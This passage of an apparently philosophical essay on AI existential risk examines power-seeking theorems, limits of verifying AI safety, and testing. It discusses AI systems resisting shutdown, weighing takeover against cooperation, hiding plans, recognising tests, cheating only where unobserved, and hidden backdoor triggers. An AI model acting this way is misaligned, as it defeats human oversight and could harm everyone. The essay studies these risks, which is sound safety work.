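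### An argument from moral philosophy

A different argument, which Dung attributes to Olle Häggström, tries to derive motivation directly from knowledge. It combines three views. The first is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The second is that people can know moral truths. The third is a strong form of moral internalism, on which anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. If all three are correct, a superintelligence would discover what it ought to do and be motivated to do it.

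In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of the specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% towards its opposite, externalism. Dung adds that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the share who accept both realism and internalism may be fairly small. Many internalists also hold a weaker version, in which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

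Dung argues that even the strong version of internalism provides no protection. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists accept that such a person could exist but deny that her moral judgements are sincere, perhaps because she uses words like "ought" without fully meaning them. Similarly, if a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but everyone would still be dead.

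A system could be better than any human at engineering, persuasion and war without making sincere moral judgements. An internalist could insist that such a system lacks some knowledge that people have, and so doesn't count as a superintelligence, but people would have the same reason to worry about it.

### When doing the right thing doesn't save people

Even if a superintelligence discovered moral truths and acted on them, it might not keep humanity alive. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might accept them, although they don't advocate this view themselves. They note that extinction need not involve harming anybody, since people might, for example, stop having children.

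Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists three of the reasons philosophers have published for thinking that a future without humanity might not be so bad: creating happy people doesn't make the world better, our descendants might suffer, and our replacements might be wiser and more numerous. None of these settles the matter, and most people would reject the conclusion. But if morality is something a superintelligence could discover, we can't assume we already know what it would find.

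Müller and Cannon suggest that if extinction were the most ethical outcome, we probably shouldn't call it a risk, and Dung thinks we probably ought not to resist it. These conclusions seem hasty. Humanity would still be gone even if extinction were right, and people deciding whether to build a superintelligence would want to know about it beforehand. They would also have trouble telling a system that had discovered a surprising moral truth from a very persuasive one that had made a moral mistake. Careful people who wanted humanity to survive would have to give their systems a specific concern for human survival, rather than rely on the systems being good.

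### Why different goals might lead to the same means

If intelligence doesn't bring good goals, it might still lead machines to seek dangerous means to the goals they have. A robot that wants to make paperclips or cure cancer has the same reason to avoid being switched off as Russell's coffee-fetching robot. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 set out the general claim, called instrumental convergence, that agents with many different goals would have reason to seek the same means. The means usually listed are survival, resources, information, greater intelligence and keeping one's present goals, all of which can count as forms of power. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and turns the planet into computers to help with the proof.

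Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents would seek power, and that they would seek so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control. Only the last and strongest claim would make instrumental convergence an existential risk. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

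Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may want power without wanting to destroy its rivals, because it may care at least somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because states also hold back out of fear of retaliation, which a superintelligence might not need to worry about. But they are right that a moderate desire for power need not lead to extinction.

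Some also dispute other items on the list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that a rational agent has no general reason to keep its goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't neglecting the means to any goal it has. If this is right, it weakens Dung's explanation of why a superintelligence wouldn't reconsider its aims. However, when an agent decides whether to let somebody change its goal, it still has the old one, so the agent that maximises happiness would keep its reason to resist.

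The argument depends on the idea that power "promotes" an agent's goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* contends that neither of two leading accounts of promotion supports the dangerous version of the thesis.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to replace these intuitions with mathematics. They studied an agent that moves between a finite number of states, such as places in a room, and always acts to maximize a reward that depends on its state. They defined the agent's power in a state as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many possible goals. Being tied up leaves a person with little power in this sense, because it gets in the way of most goals.

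A simplified version of one of their examples shows how the theorem works. An agent can shut down, go left into a room with one place to stay, or go right into a room with two. It can't go back after choosing a room or shutting down. It cares only about where it ends up and values the four possible end states differently, so there are 24 ways it could rank them. The power column is based on each state's value being equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

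| First move | End states it can then choose from | Power | Rankings for which this move is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | 0.50 | 6 of 24 |
| Go left | 1 | 0.50 | 6 of 24 |
| Go right | 2 | 0.67 | 12 of 24 |

So going right is the best move for half of all rankings, and 18 of the 24 favour staying switched on. Those 18 do so because they rank one of the three other end states first, not because the agent fears being shut down.

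The proof relies on symmetry. If a ranking puts shutting down first, swapping the value of shutting down with that of the first place on the right makes going right best. Every ranking that favours shutting down therefore has a partner that favours going right. The rankings that put the second place on the right at the top also favour going right, and they aren't among these partners, so more rankings favour going right than shutting down. Turner and colleagues' theorem extends this argument to any situation in which one set of options contains a relabelled copy of another. They don't have to assume that the agent's goal comes from a particular distribution, because the result holds for the rearrangements of any starting goal.

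The more options a choice keeps open, the larger the share of goals that favour it. In the original example, Turner and colleagues showed that at least half of the rearrangements of any goal favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli's follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised this to at least three-quarters. In the video game Pac-Man, dying at once leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other end states within reach. The follow-up suggests that perhaps only one goal in a million would make immediate death the best choice.

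Keeping options open can be harmless. Turner and colleagues point out that an agent crossing a room with a vase in it would tend not to break the vase straight away, because it could never have an unbroken vase again. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the best policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say they don't yet understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. In some environments, seeking power is a detour for most goals.

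### What counting goals can't show

Thorstad has three complaints about the theorem. The simplest is that showing that agents tend to avoid shutdown doesn't show that they would try to disempower humanity. Whether an agent would resist being switched off is important if it is already trying to do that, but an agent may want to stay on so that it can help people, drink green tea or save the whales.

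He also proposes an easy way to get around the theorem, which is to replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. In each state it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains more options than the rest of the world, and by the same reasoning most goals favour going there. Either developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, which is hard to believe, or a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same. But if the agent can ignore the number of states in Dreamland, we can't infer much about what it will do from the number of states outside.

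Dreamland is a good objection to counting possible goals, but a weaker one to the original argument about coffee. A robot that wants to fetch coffee wouldn't go to Dreamland, because there is no coffee there. It would also avoid being switched off, because then it couldn't fetch the coffee. Neither conclusion depends on counting possible goals. The older, informal argument therefore still holds for agents that want something in the outside world and care about little else, but it can't show that trained agents will be like that.

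Thorstad's remaining objection is that the rearrangements of an agent's goal may be unrelated to the goals it could easily have had. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. One rearrangement swaps these values, but he was never at much risk of having it. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the share of rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to be a criminal. Turner and colleagues partly accept this, writing that under their conditions an arbitrary goal should be expected to favour seeking power, but that designers usually try to choose a good goal.

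This objection is especially strong if humanity is careful, because people would work very hard to get the goals right rather than pick them at random. Most of the rearrangements that the theorem counts would be very far from anything they might produce. The theorem doesn't describe the distribution of goals that training does produce.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, supposes that an agent's desires are random and still finds less support for the alarming conclusion than Bostrom did. Random desires make an agent somewhat more likely to prefer choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve its present desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open, but argues that disempowering people could instead remove options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

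Gallow also warns against making the thesis true by definition. If "power" just means the ability to achieve your ends without giving anything up, of course it is useful, but it doesn't follow that an agent would take over a power station.

### When great power is within reach

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a version of the idea that avoids these problems. He leaves out the rewards and rooms, and considers any situation that consists of a finite series of choices and chance events. To represent complete ignorance about what an agent wants, he gives it random goals. Its values for the final outcomes come from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no set of values in advance, and gives zero probability to the agent caring about nothing. Tarsney then compares positions by the sets of *lotteries* they offer, where a lottery is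 a list of outcomes and their probabilities.

The easiest case is when one position offers everything that another does, and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the position that offers more. Survival and free information both fit this pattern fairly well. An agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened after its death, and it can also do other things. An agent that receives free information can always ignore it.

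A stronger result holds when one position would let the agent do at least slightly better than another at whatever it wants, as having more money, energy or computing power might. An agent with random goals is then practically certain to choose the better position, and would even accept some risk to reach it.

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney tries to cover such choices by looking only at the range of outcomes an option includes and ignoring which outcomes they are, much as Turner and colleagues did. This works less well, as the following choice shows.

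| Choice | Chance of outcome A | Chance of outcome B | Chance of outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go up | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Go down, first option | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |
| Go down, second option | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 |

Going down offers a wider range because it has two options, one of which is the same as going up with A and B swapped. But the agent should go up if it prefers A to B, and down if it prefers B to A. With random goals, each preference is equally likely, so the extra option doesn't make the agent more likely to go down. Agents are never less likely to choose the wider range than the narrower one, but sometimes they are equally likely to choose either.

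Tarsney also proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank every pair of options. In many situations, people would need to know something about what an agent wants to predict what it would do. He thinks instrumental convergence contains some truth but may be of limited use for prediction.

He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome it liked would have every option that any other position offers, so no detailed comparison would be necessary. The exception covers the case that matters most here, because a superintelligence might have to choose between its present options and control of the world, a choice a household robot rarely faces.

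Some invented figures show how this fits with Thorstad's point about other values. Suppose an agent gets 80 out of 100 by cooperating with people, 100 by taking over, and 0 if it tries and fails. If it has a 70% chance of success, it should cooperate, since trying is worth only 70 on average. At 90%, it should try. Now suppose it also cares about people, enough to reduce the value of a takeover from 100 to 70. It should then cooperate even if it is certain to succeed. A fairly modest concern for people is enough to prevent a takeover attempt in this case, though a concern that reduced the value by only 5 wouldn't be.

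So if people are careful, the danger depends on whether their AI systems would care enough about them once the systems no longer had to. Tarsney doesn't claim to have shown that they wouldn't. The argument for catastrophe also assumes that developers can't be very confident that training has removed a default tendency to seek power, and that a superhuman agent with this tendency would be dangerous. He is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument, because it isn't clear how hard such agents will be to align.

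### What trained systems suggest

Thorstad thinks that dramatic misalignment becomes less likely as systems become more capable. Most of the standard examples of misalignment involve very simple agents. One learned to open chests with keys, but in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Another was supposed to water tomatoes, and learned to put a bucket over its head so it couldn't see the dry ones. A language model that has read about nearly every area of human knowledge could explain why both are mistakes.

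Thorstad tried out a well-known example from Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence that has to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the same sole aim, and it suggested sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours, it refused and explained that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

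The answer shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, which Russell's imagined system does not seem to understand. But it is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would want, because Dung's hypothetical paperclip maximiser would also answer a question about ethics correctly. Thorstad himself accepts that a system that wished to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans.

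Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, suspect that many people implicitly assume that better performance brings better morals. Even a more capable system with good intentions might not cooperate well with others. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that developers mostly train and test AI systems against a world that doesn't respond to them. Once people and other machines start adapting to a system, the patterns it learned may stop holding, and a more capable system may provoke larger reactions. They cite earlier research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. The paper makes an argument about AI design and doesn't test superintelligence, but it gives a reason to doubt that greater capability automatically brings cooperation.

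The pattern of a system's mistakes is also more informative than their number. Suppose two systems each do something harmful in 1% of tests. One makes erratic errors that differ each time and often undo each other. It could cause serious accidents, but it would struggle to carry out a long plan against people trying to stop it. The other behaves badly only when it wants something, and its harmful actions all serve the same end. Greater capability would probably help the first system make fewer errors, but it would make the second better at getting what it wants.

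Developers could try to distinguish accidental failures from those that serve a goal by repeating each test many times, to see whether the same failures recur and whether they share a purpose. They could then compare weaker and stronger models on the same tasks. If the remaining failures became more random as models improved, accidents would be the greater concern. If they became more consistent, the arguments about AI seeking power would deserve more weight. But these tests can reveal a goal only if the system acts on it while being tested.

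## Whether careful developers could know that a superintelligence is safe

A test shows what a system did on one occasion, but the system may act differently with more power. Developers who wanted more assurance might look for a mathematical proof of safety. Some researchers think mathematics rules out such a proof, which would mean that even a careful humanity could never know that a superintelligence was safe. The theorems they rely on are correct but concern a harder task than the one developers would face.

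### Why no checker works for every program

In 1936 Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every computer program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Running a program answers the question only if it stops, because a program that has run for a year might stop tomorrow or run forever. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a much broader result about properties of what programs do, such as giving the answer 7 to at least one question. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it.

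*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applied this reasoning to AI. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether running it would harm people. An engineer could take any program and write a second one that runs the first in isolation and then harms people if the first one stops. The second program is harmful exactly when the first one stops, so the checker would also solve Turing's problem. Nothing can do that, so no such checker exists. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, if containing it means blocking it whenever it would harm people and letting it act the rest of the time.

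*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a program that checks the even numbers above 2 one by one and opens a safe if it ever finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have long suspected, but never proved, that no such number exists. Anyone who could certify that the program will keep the safe shut would have proved this conjecture. The program passed tests of up to a million steps, but those tests don't show whether it would open the safe later.

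Pérez-Acle also shows that violations can be easier to prove than compliance. If the rule is "never open the safe", seeing a program open the safe proves a violation, but no system of checkable evidence can clear every program that obeys the rule. If the rule is "every customer eventually gets an answer", no system can clear every program that obeys it or confirm every violation, because a customer who is still waiting may yet get an answer. People would presumably want a superintelligence to help them as well as leave them unharmed, and it is harder to certify that it will help.

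These proofs assume unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. In principle, a checker could go through every state that a real computer can reach, but a computer with only a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, far more than anyone could ever check. Checking what a program does within a time limit can also be slow. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about what programs do within a given time must, for some programs, take about that long.

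### Proving one program safe

Developers only have to judge the program they intend to run, not every program that anyone could write. Someone who gathers mushrooms can eat safely without identifying every species in the forest, as long as she picks only the few she knows. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge therefore pointed out, in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), that the result leaves room for practical work on the safety of future systems.

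Pérez-Acle reaches a similar conclusion. A gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it has to allow and no program it has to refuse. Careful people wouldn't have to allow any superintelligence, so they could always refuse when in doubt. Their main problem would be that the list might not include any program worth running.

Pérez-Acle also simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that the theoretical obstacle rarely arose. It always arose for programs written to defeat the checker, such as those that run a copy of the checker on themselves and then do the opposite of what it predicts. A hostile superintelligence might well write such programs, but a gatekeeper that rejected everything it couldn't certify would reject them.

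In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should build systems out of parts they have already proved safe, rather than build an arbitrary system and inspect it afterwards. Their main requirement is that the system always stops within a set number of steps. A second program, the judge, can then examine each output before it has any effect and replace any that breaks the rules with a harmless one. This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge.

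Melo and colleagues acknowledge that stopping doesn't make a system aligned, and that defining the judge is the main difficulty. They also warn that the guarantee can fail when someone turns the system into an agent by running it in a loop. A judge that checks outputs one at a time might approve each step of a harmful plan.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the appeal to proof, and replied that proof techniques work only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligence would have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. This is a reasonable doubt about how useful a provable system would be, but their theorem doesn't support it. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) supports it more directly, with a proof that any fixed verifier that never wrongly approves anything will fail to approve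 some acceptable behaviour once that behaviour is complex enough. So some of a superintelligence's best ideas might be harmless but too complicated to certify.

If a system can rewrite itself, a safety proof about its current version may not apply to later ones. Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a safety property will still hold after the next change. He argues against Melo and colleagues that checking one finite machine doesn't cover whatever it turns into, and concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can remain certified as safe.

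That conclusion seems too strong because, as in the earlier reply, developers don't need a method that covers all self-modifying systems. They could forbid changes altogether, or allow only those that come with a new proof. Gumbau Mezquita rightly regards such restrictions as sacrifices, since a system that must wait for a proof can't improve as freely as one that needn't. A company in a race might refuse to accept them, but a careful humanity has no rival to worry about.

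### What a proof would leave out

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, 2024) presents the most developed plan for provable safety. The table applies the plan's three parts to one of the paper's examples, an AI system that decides which DNA sequences a laboratory may make. The last column lists some possible errors.

| Part | What it does | In the DNA example | How it might be wrong |
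|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts the effects of what the system does | Relates the structure of molecules to disease | It omits a way in which a sequence can cause disease |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | Rejects sequences that could help to produce pathogens or toxic chemicals | It covers known kinds of harm but not a new kind |
| Verifier | Proves that the system meets the specification, if the world model is right | Shows that the risk from a sequence stays below a set limit | The verifier or the hardware it runs on has a flaw |

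The verifier may be the easiest part to trust. Checking a proof is much simpler than finding one, and according to *Provably safe systems* (2023), a few hundred lines of human-written code could be enough for a verifier. People would have to understand the verifier and the specification, but not the superintelligence or even the proof.

But even a flawless proof doesn't show that a system is safe if the proof relies on a wrong model of the world. Boeing's engineers could have proved that a crack would stop at the next strap, but the proof would have held only for an aircraft whose skin was properly bonded. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several ways to build world models, from letting engineers write them by hand to deriving them from the laws of physics. Even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic to people, since that also depends on facts about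 human cells. A model of society would also have to cover human behaviour, which nobody can predict in detail. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore have the model list a range of things people might do, and require the system to be safe whichever of them people did.

Developers can also allow for errors in the model. Suppose it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. If somebody has proved that the system is safe for n steps according to the model, the system will really be safe for all of them with a probability of at least

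(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in a million, this is 99.9% for a thousand steps but only about 37% for a million steps. A superintelligence that ran for years would take far more than a million steps. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest running some systems for a limited time and shutting them down unless they pass verification again. That shortens each proof, but the risks still add up over repeated runs unless people also improve the model.

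Advocates of safety proofs argue that the world is not too complicated to model. In many of the most worrying scenarios, they say, an AI system carries out complicated plans very reliably, which it could do only with an accurate model of the world. So if a system is capable enough to be dangerous, good enough models must be possible. This shows that such a model could exist, but the superintelligence might have it while the developers don't. Advocates also point out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a proof at least makes those assumptions explicit so that other people can challenge them.

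Defining harm is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could use a proxy for harm, but this would raise the same problem as the agent that maximised happiness and destroyed beauty. A proof would make this worse in one respect, since people might trust a certified system more.

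Narrower specifications are much more manageable. Developers might prove that nobody can log in to a machine without the right password, or that a chip stops working after a certain date. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends such proofs for the computers that run AI systems, while accepting that they can't remove every risk. They could help contain a superintelligence, but a proof that it can't leave a computer wouldn't cover what it might persuade people to do.

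The full plan is still only a goal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety among its research priorities and notes that sound models based on physical laws "remain challenging to construct". In 2026, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* still described verifiable world models as a vision for the next generation of agents. This doesn't show that careful people couldn't achieve the plan with enough time.

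### When the safety argument may be wrong

Suppose they do get there, and a team of excellent scientists concludes that a superintelligence has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an existential catastrophe. That figure isn't the risk. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, it is the risk if the team's argument is sound. The argument may also contain a mistake that nobody has noticed, so

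total risk = (risk if the argument is sound) × (chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is unsound) × (chance that it is unsound).

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it is. Then the second part of the sum is 0.1%, and the total is about the same, which is a thousand times the team's figure. Making the calculation more precise wouldn't help, because the total can't fall below the chance that the argument is unsound multiplied by the risk if it is.

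The next table shows how the total changes when the team's own figure stays at one in a million.

| Chance that the argument is unsound | Total if the risk is then 0.1% | Total if the risk is then 10% | Total if the risk is then 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

How much a safety argument should reassure people depends on what would happen if it were wrong, as well as on how likely it is to be wrong. A bridge will probably stand even if the argument for its safety fails, but if Yudkowsky is right, a superintelligence whose safety argument fails will probably kill everyone. Two people could therefore accept the same proof and agree about how likely it is to contain a mistake, but still disagree enormously about whether to go ahead, because the one who was less worried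 to begin with would think a mistake less likely to lead to disaster.

Mistakes are common even when people have good reason to avoid them. Ord and colleagues cite studies of hospital drug charts that suggest an error in about 1–2% of doses. Another study estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred scientific papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. An argument with many steps has many chances to go wrong. One safety case for a particle collider in New York State needed about 30 steps to conclude that the chance of turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error in the argument would be about 0.3%, which is far larger than the risk it was meant to rule out.

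That safety case had a flaw that the experts missed. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space hadn't destroyed the Earth or the stars we can see. But if such disasters were common, the only people left to notice would be on planets that had escaped, and they would see the same evidence. Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so the flaw did no harm.

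The history of nuclear weapons includes one reassuring calculation that was right and another that was badly wrong. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and burn the planet. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that this was practically impossible, and it did not happen when the first bomb exploded in 1945. In 1954 designers at Los Alamos predicted that a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the underlying physics, but their model left out the contribution of one kind of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman.

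Both predictions came from first-rate physicists who knew the stakes were high. A more careful team might have caught the mistake about lithium, but a safety argument for a superintelligence would probably rest on a far less mature science than nuclear physics.

Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in the theory, the model and the calculation. Software that checks proofs can almost eliminate errors in the calculation, but it can't show whether the theory or the model is adequate. The prediction for the Castle Bravo nuclear test relied on a faulty model. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of a gap in the theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet from within.

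Developers could be more confident that a superintelligence is safe if they had several independent arguments for it. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is one in 10,000. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used three lines of argument, so that if small black holes didn't evaporate as expected, there would still be other reasons to think them harmless. Careful developers could do the same for a superintelligence by combining a proof with tests and physical barriers. But if all three depended on the same mistaken idea of what the system could do, the risk would be higher than multiplying the probabilities suggests.

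Some people object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can be completely certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no more reason to expect a disaster from dropping it than from holding on to it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the objection hardly applies to AI, where the probabilities people have claimed are far from tiny. The formula also doesn't forbid building a superintelligence. It implies that people who have decided how much risk to accept can't meet their target by relying on a very small probability from a single argument.

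### What tests can establish

Most of what people know about the safety of today's AI systems comes from testing, including attempts by hired experts to make the systems misbehave. Dalrymple and colleagues note that experts evaluated ChatGPT for several months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Someone could also use cryptography to hide a trigger for misbehavior in a model, making the trigger extremely hard to find.

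Even a perfect test record is limited evidence that a system is safe. To be 95% confident that a system fails in fewer than one task in a million, testers need about three million independent tasks without a failure. The tasks also have to resemble the ones the system will meet later. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million safe miles. If other drivers learn that it always gives way and start to cut in front of it, those miles become a poor predictor of its safety. People would probably use a superintelligence to change the world, so the conditions it faced later would almost certainly differ from those in its tests.

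A system may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the output of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in safety tests sometimes included remarks that the situation looked like a test. Such remarks don't show bad intentions, since a well-meaning model might notice the same clues. But if a model can tell that it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Developers can make their tests more realistic, but more capable models will presumably get better at telling tests from real use.

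Theory can make tests more informative. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite. Once engineers understood the forces involved, the failure rate fell to less than 0.4% per decade, and they could predict from tests of materials how a new bridge would behave. Developers don't yet have a comparable theory of how neural networks apply what they learn to new situations. Such a theory might let them predict the behaviour of a superintelligence from tests of weaker systems. Careful people could refuse to build a superintelligence until they had that theory, although the engineers of the 1870s learned partly from bridges that collapsed.

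### Smarter people and artificial assistants

If human limits are the problem, people might try to raise them, as they have in mathematics. In 1989 two researchers found a very simple theoretical computer, with only five internal states, that runs for 47,176,870 steps before stopping. To show that no other five-state machine of the same kind ran longer before stopping, somebody had to prove that every remaining candidate would run forever. When Alfonseca and colleagues discussed the problem in 2016, about 40 machines were still unresolved. An online collaboration settled the last of them in 2024 and confirmed its proof with a computer. No general method exists for such problems, but people with good tools solved this one, though it took them 35 years even for such tiny machines.

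AI systems could speed up this kind of work. Dalrymple and colleagues propose training one that knows only mathematics and computer science and does nothing except look for proofs. *AI Security Priorities* likewise expects that AI systems that write code could make it much easier to produce proofs about software. Careful people should welcome this help even from systems they don't trust. A dishonest system could waste their time, but a sound checking program would reject any proof that contained a mistake.

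People couldn't check other kinds of help so easily. An AI system might suggest a definition of harm, or find a case in which two definitions give different results. People would still have to decide whether a definition captured what they cared about, and no program could confirm that they had decided correctly. If they relied on a very capable assistant for advice, they would need a reason to trust it. Gumbau Mezquita argues that using one general AI system to supervise another only moves the problem, because somebody has to verify the supervisor too. Gumbau Mezquita overlooks the possibility that a weaker and better-understood system could do part of the supervising, but the argument is a good objection to any plan in which people hand over the hardest judgements to AI.

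People might also make themselves more intelligent, through drugs, genetic changes or devices connected to the brain. Bostrom's list of ways to control a superintelligence includes the related idea of enhancing a mind that already has good motives, such as a human one. Smarter researchers would think of more ways that a plan could fail and make fewer mistakes in their arguments. If they reduced the chance of an unsound argument from 1% to 0.1%, the total risk in the invented example above would fall from one in a thousand to one in 10,000. But enhanced people would still be choosing assumptions that no proof could confirm.

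A modest increase in human intelligence might not be enough to understand a superintelligence, and a person enhanced enough to understand one would be a kind of superintelligence herself. Other people would then have to ask whether her motives had survived the change. They would at least have some experience of judging her motives from before the enhancement, which they would not have with a neural network.

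### Safety that postpones failure

Better safety methods could also make a catastrophe worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks a friend for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only help her climb higher before she falls, so a friend who knew this should refuse. They argue that if AI will fail sooner or later, and failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, a safety measure that delays the first failure does more harm than good.

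In this argument, a failure is any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The argument doesn't depend on certainty about what the safety measure will do, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that without the measure, AI will certainly kill 10,000 people, after which everyone will give up on building more powerful systems. With it, AI will probably never fail, but if it does, it will be powerful enough to kill all eight billion people. Judged only by expected deaths, the measure is worthwhile only if the chance of that failure is below one in 800,000.

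Whether refusing the safety measure helps depends on what people would do after the first failure. If they would carry on regardless, refusing it only adds a disaster. Cappelen and his co-authors consider the reply that people learn from failures, and answer that the same argument would apply to each later climb. But a climber who breaks her ankle may decide not to climb again. Careful people would be especially likely to stop after a disaster, and they wouldn't need to wait for 10,000 deaths, because they could provoke small failures on purpose in weak systems under close supervision.

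The claim that failure is certain is also open to doubt. If the chance of failure stayed at 1% every year, the chance of a failure within a century would be about 63%, and over a long enough period it would approach certainty. If people instead halved the risk each year, starting from 1%, the total risk would stay below 2% forever. Cappelen and his co-authors doubt that safety could improve so quickly, because every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or equipment, and the last improvements are usually the hardest. They also warn that even if safety is usually ahead of danger, a brief lapse could be fatal. These are good reasons to expect trouble if AI becomes more powerful without limit.

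However, people choose whether to treat a safer system as a reason to build a more powerful one. A company under pressure from competitors probably would, but careful people could stop at a level of power they knew how to handle. The argument therefore applies most strongly to today's world, where companies are competing to build AI.

Even careful developers could wrongly conclude that a system is safe if a safety measure misled them. Suppose that a system cheats on some of its tasks, and its developers train it until they no longer find any cheating. They may have removed the tendency to cheat, or they may have taught the system to cheat only where they don't look. In the second case, the training has hidden a problem that they could have studied while the system was weak, and has given them a reason to trust the system with more power. They could reduce this danger by finding out why the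 system cheated before training the behaviour away, and by keeping some tests out of the training as an independent check on the result.

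## Whether a superintelligence could overpower people who make few mistakes

Suppose careful people build a superintelligence that passes every check but is misaligned, and it seeks power as a means to some other goal. Whether this ends in disaster depends on whether the system can overpower people despite their care.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call an AI system *prepotent* if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people couldn't stop or reverse even if everyone suddenly agreed to try. Careful people are good at reaching agreement, so the definition describes a system that would be too strong even for them.

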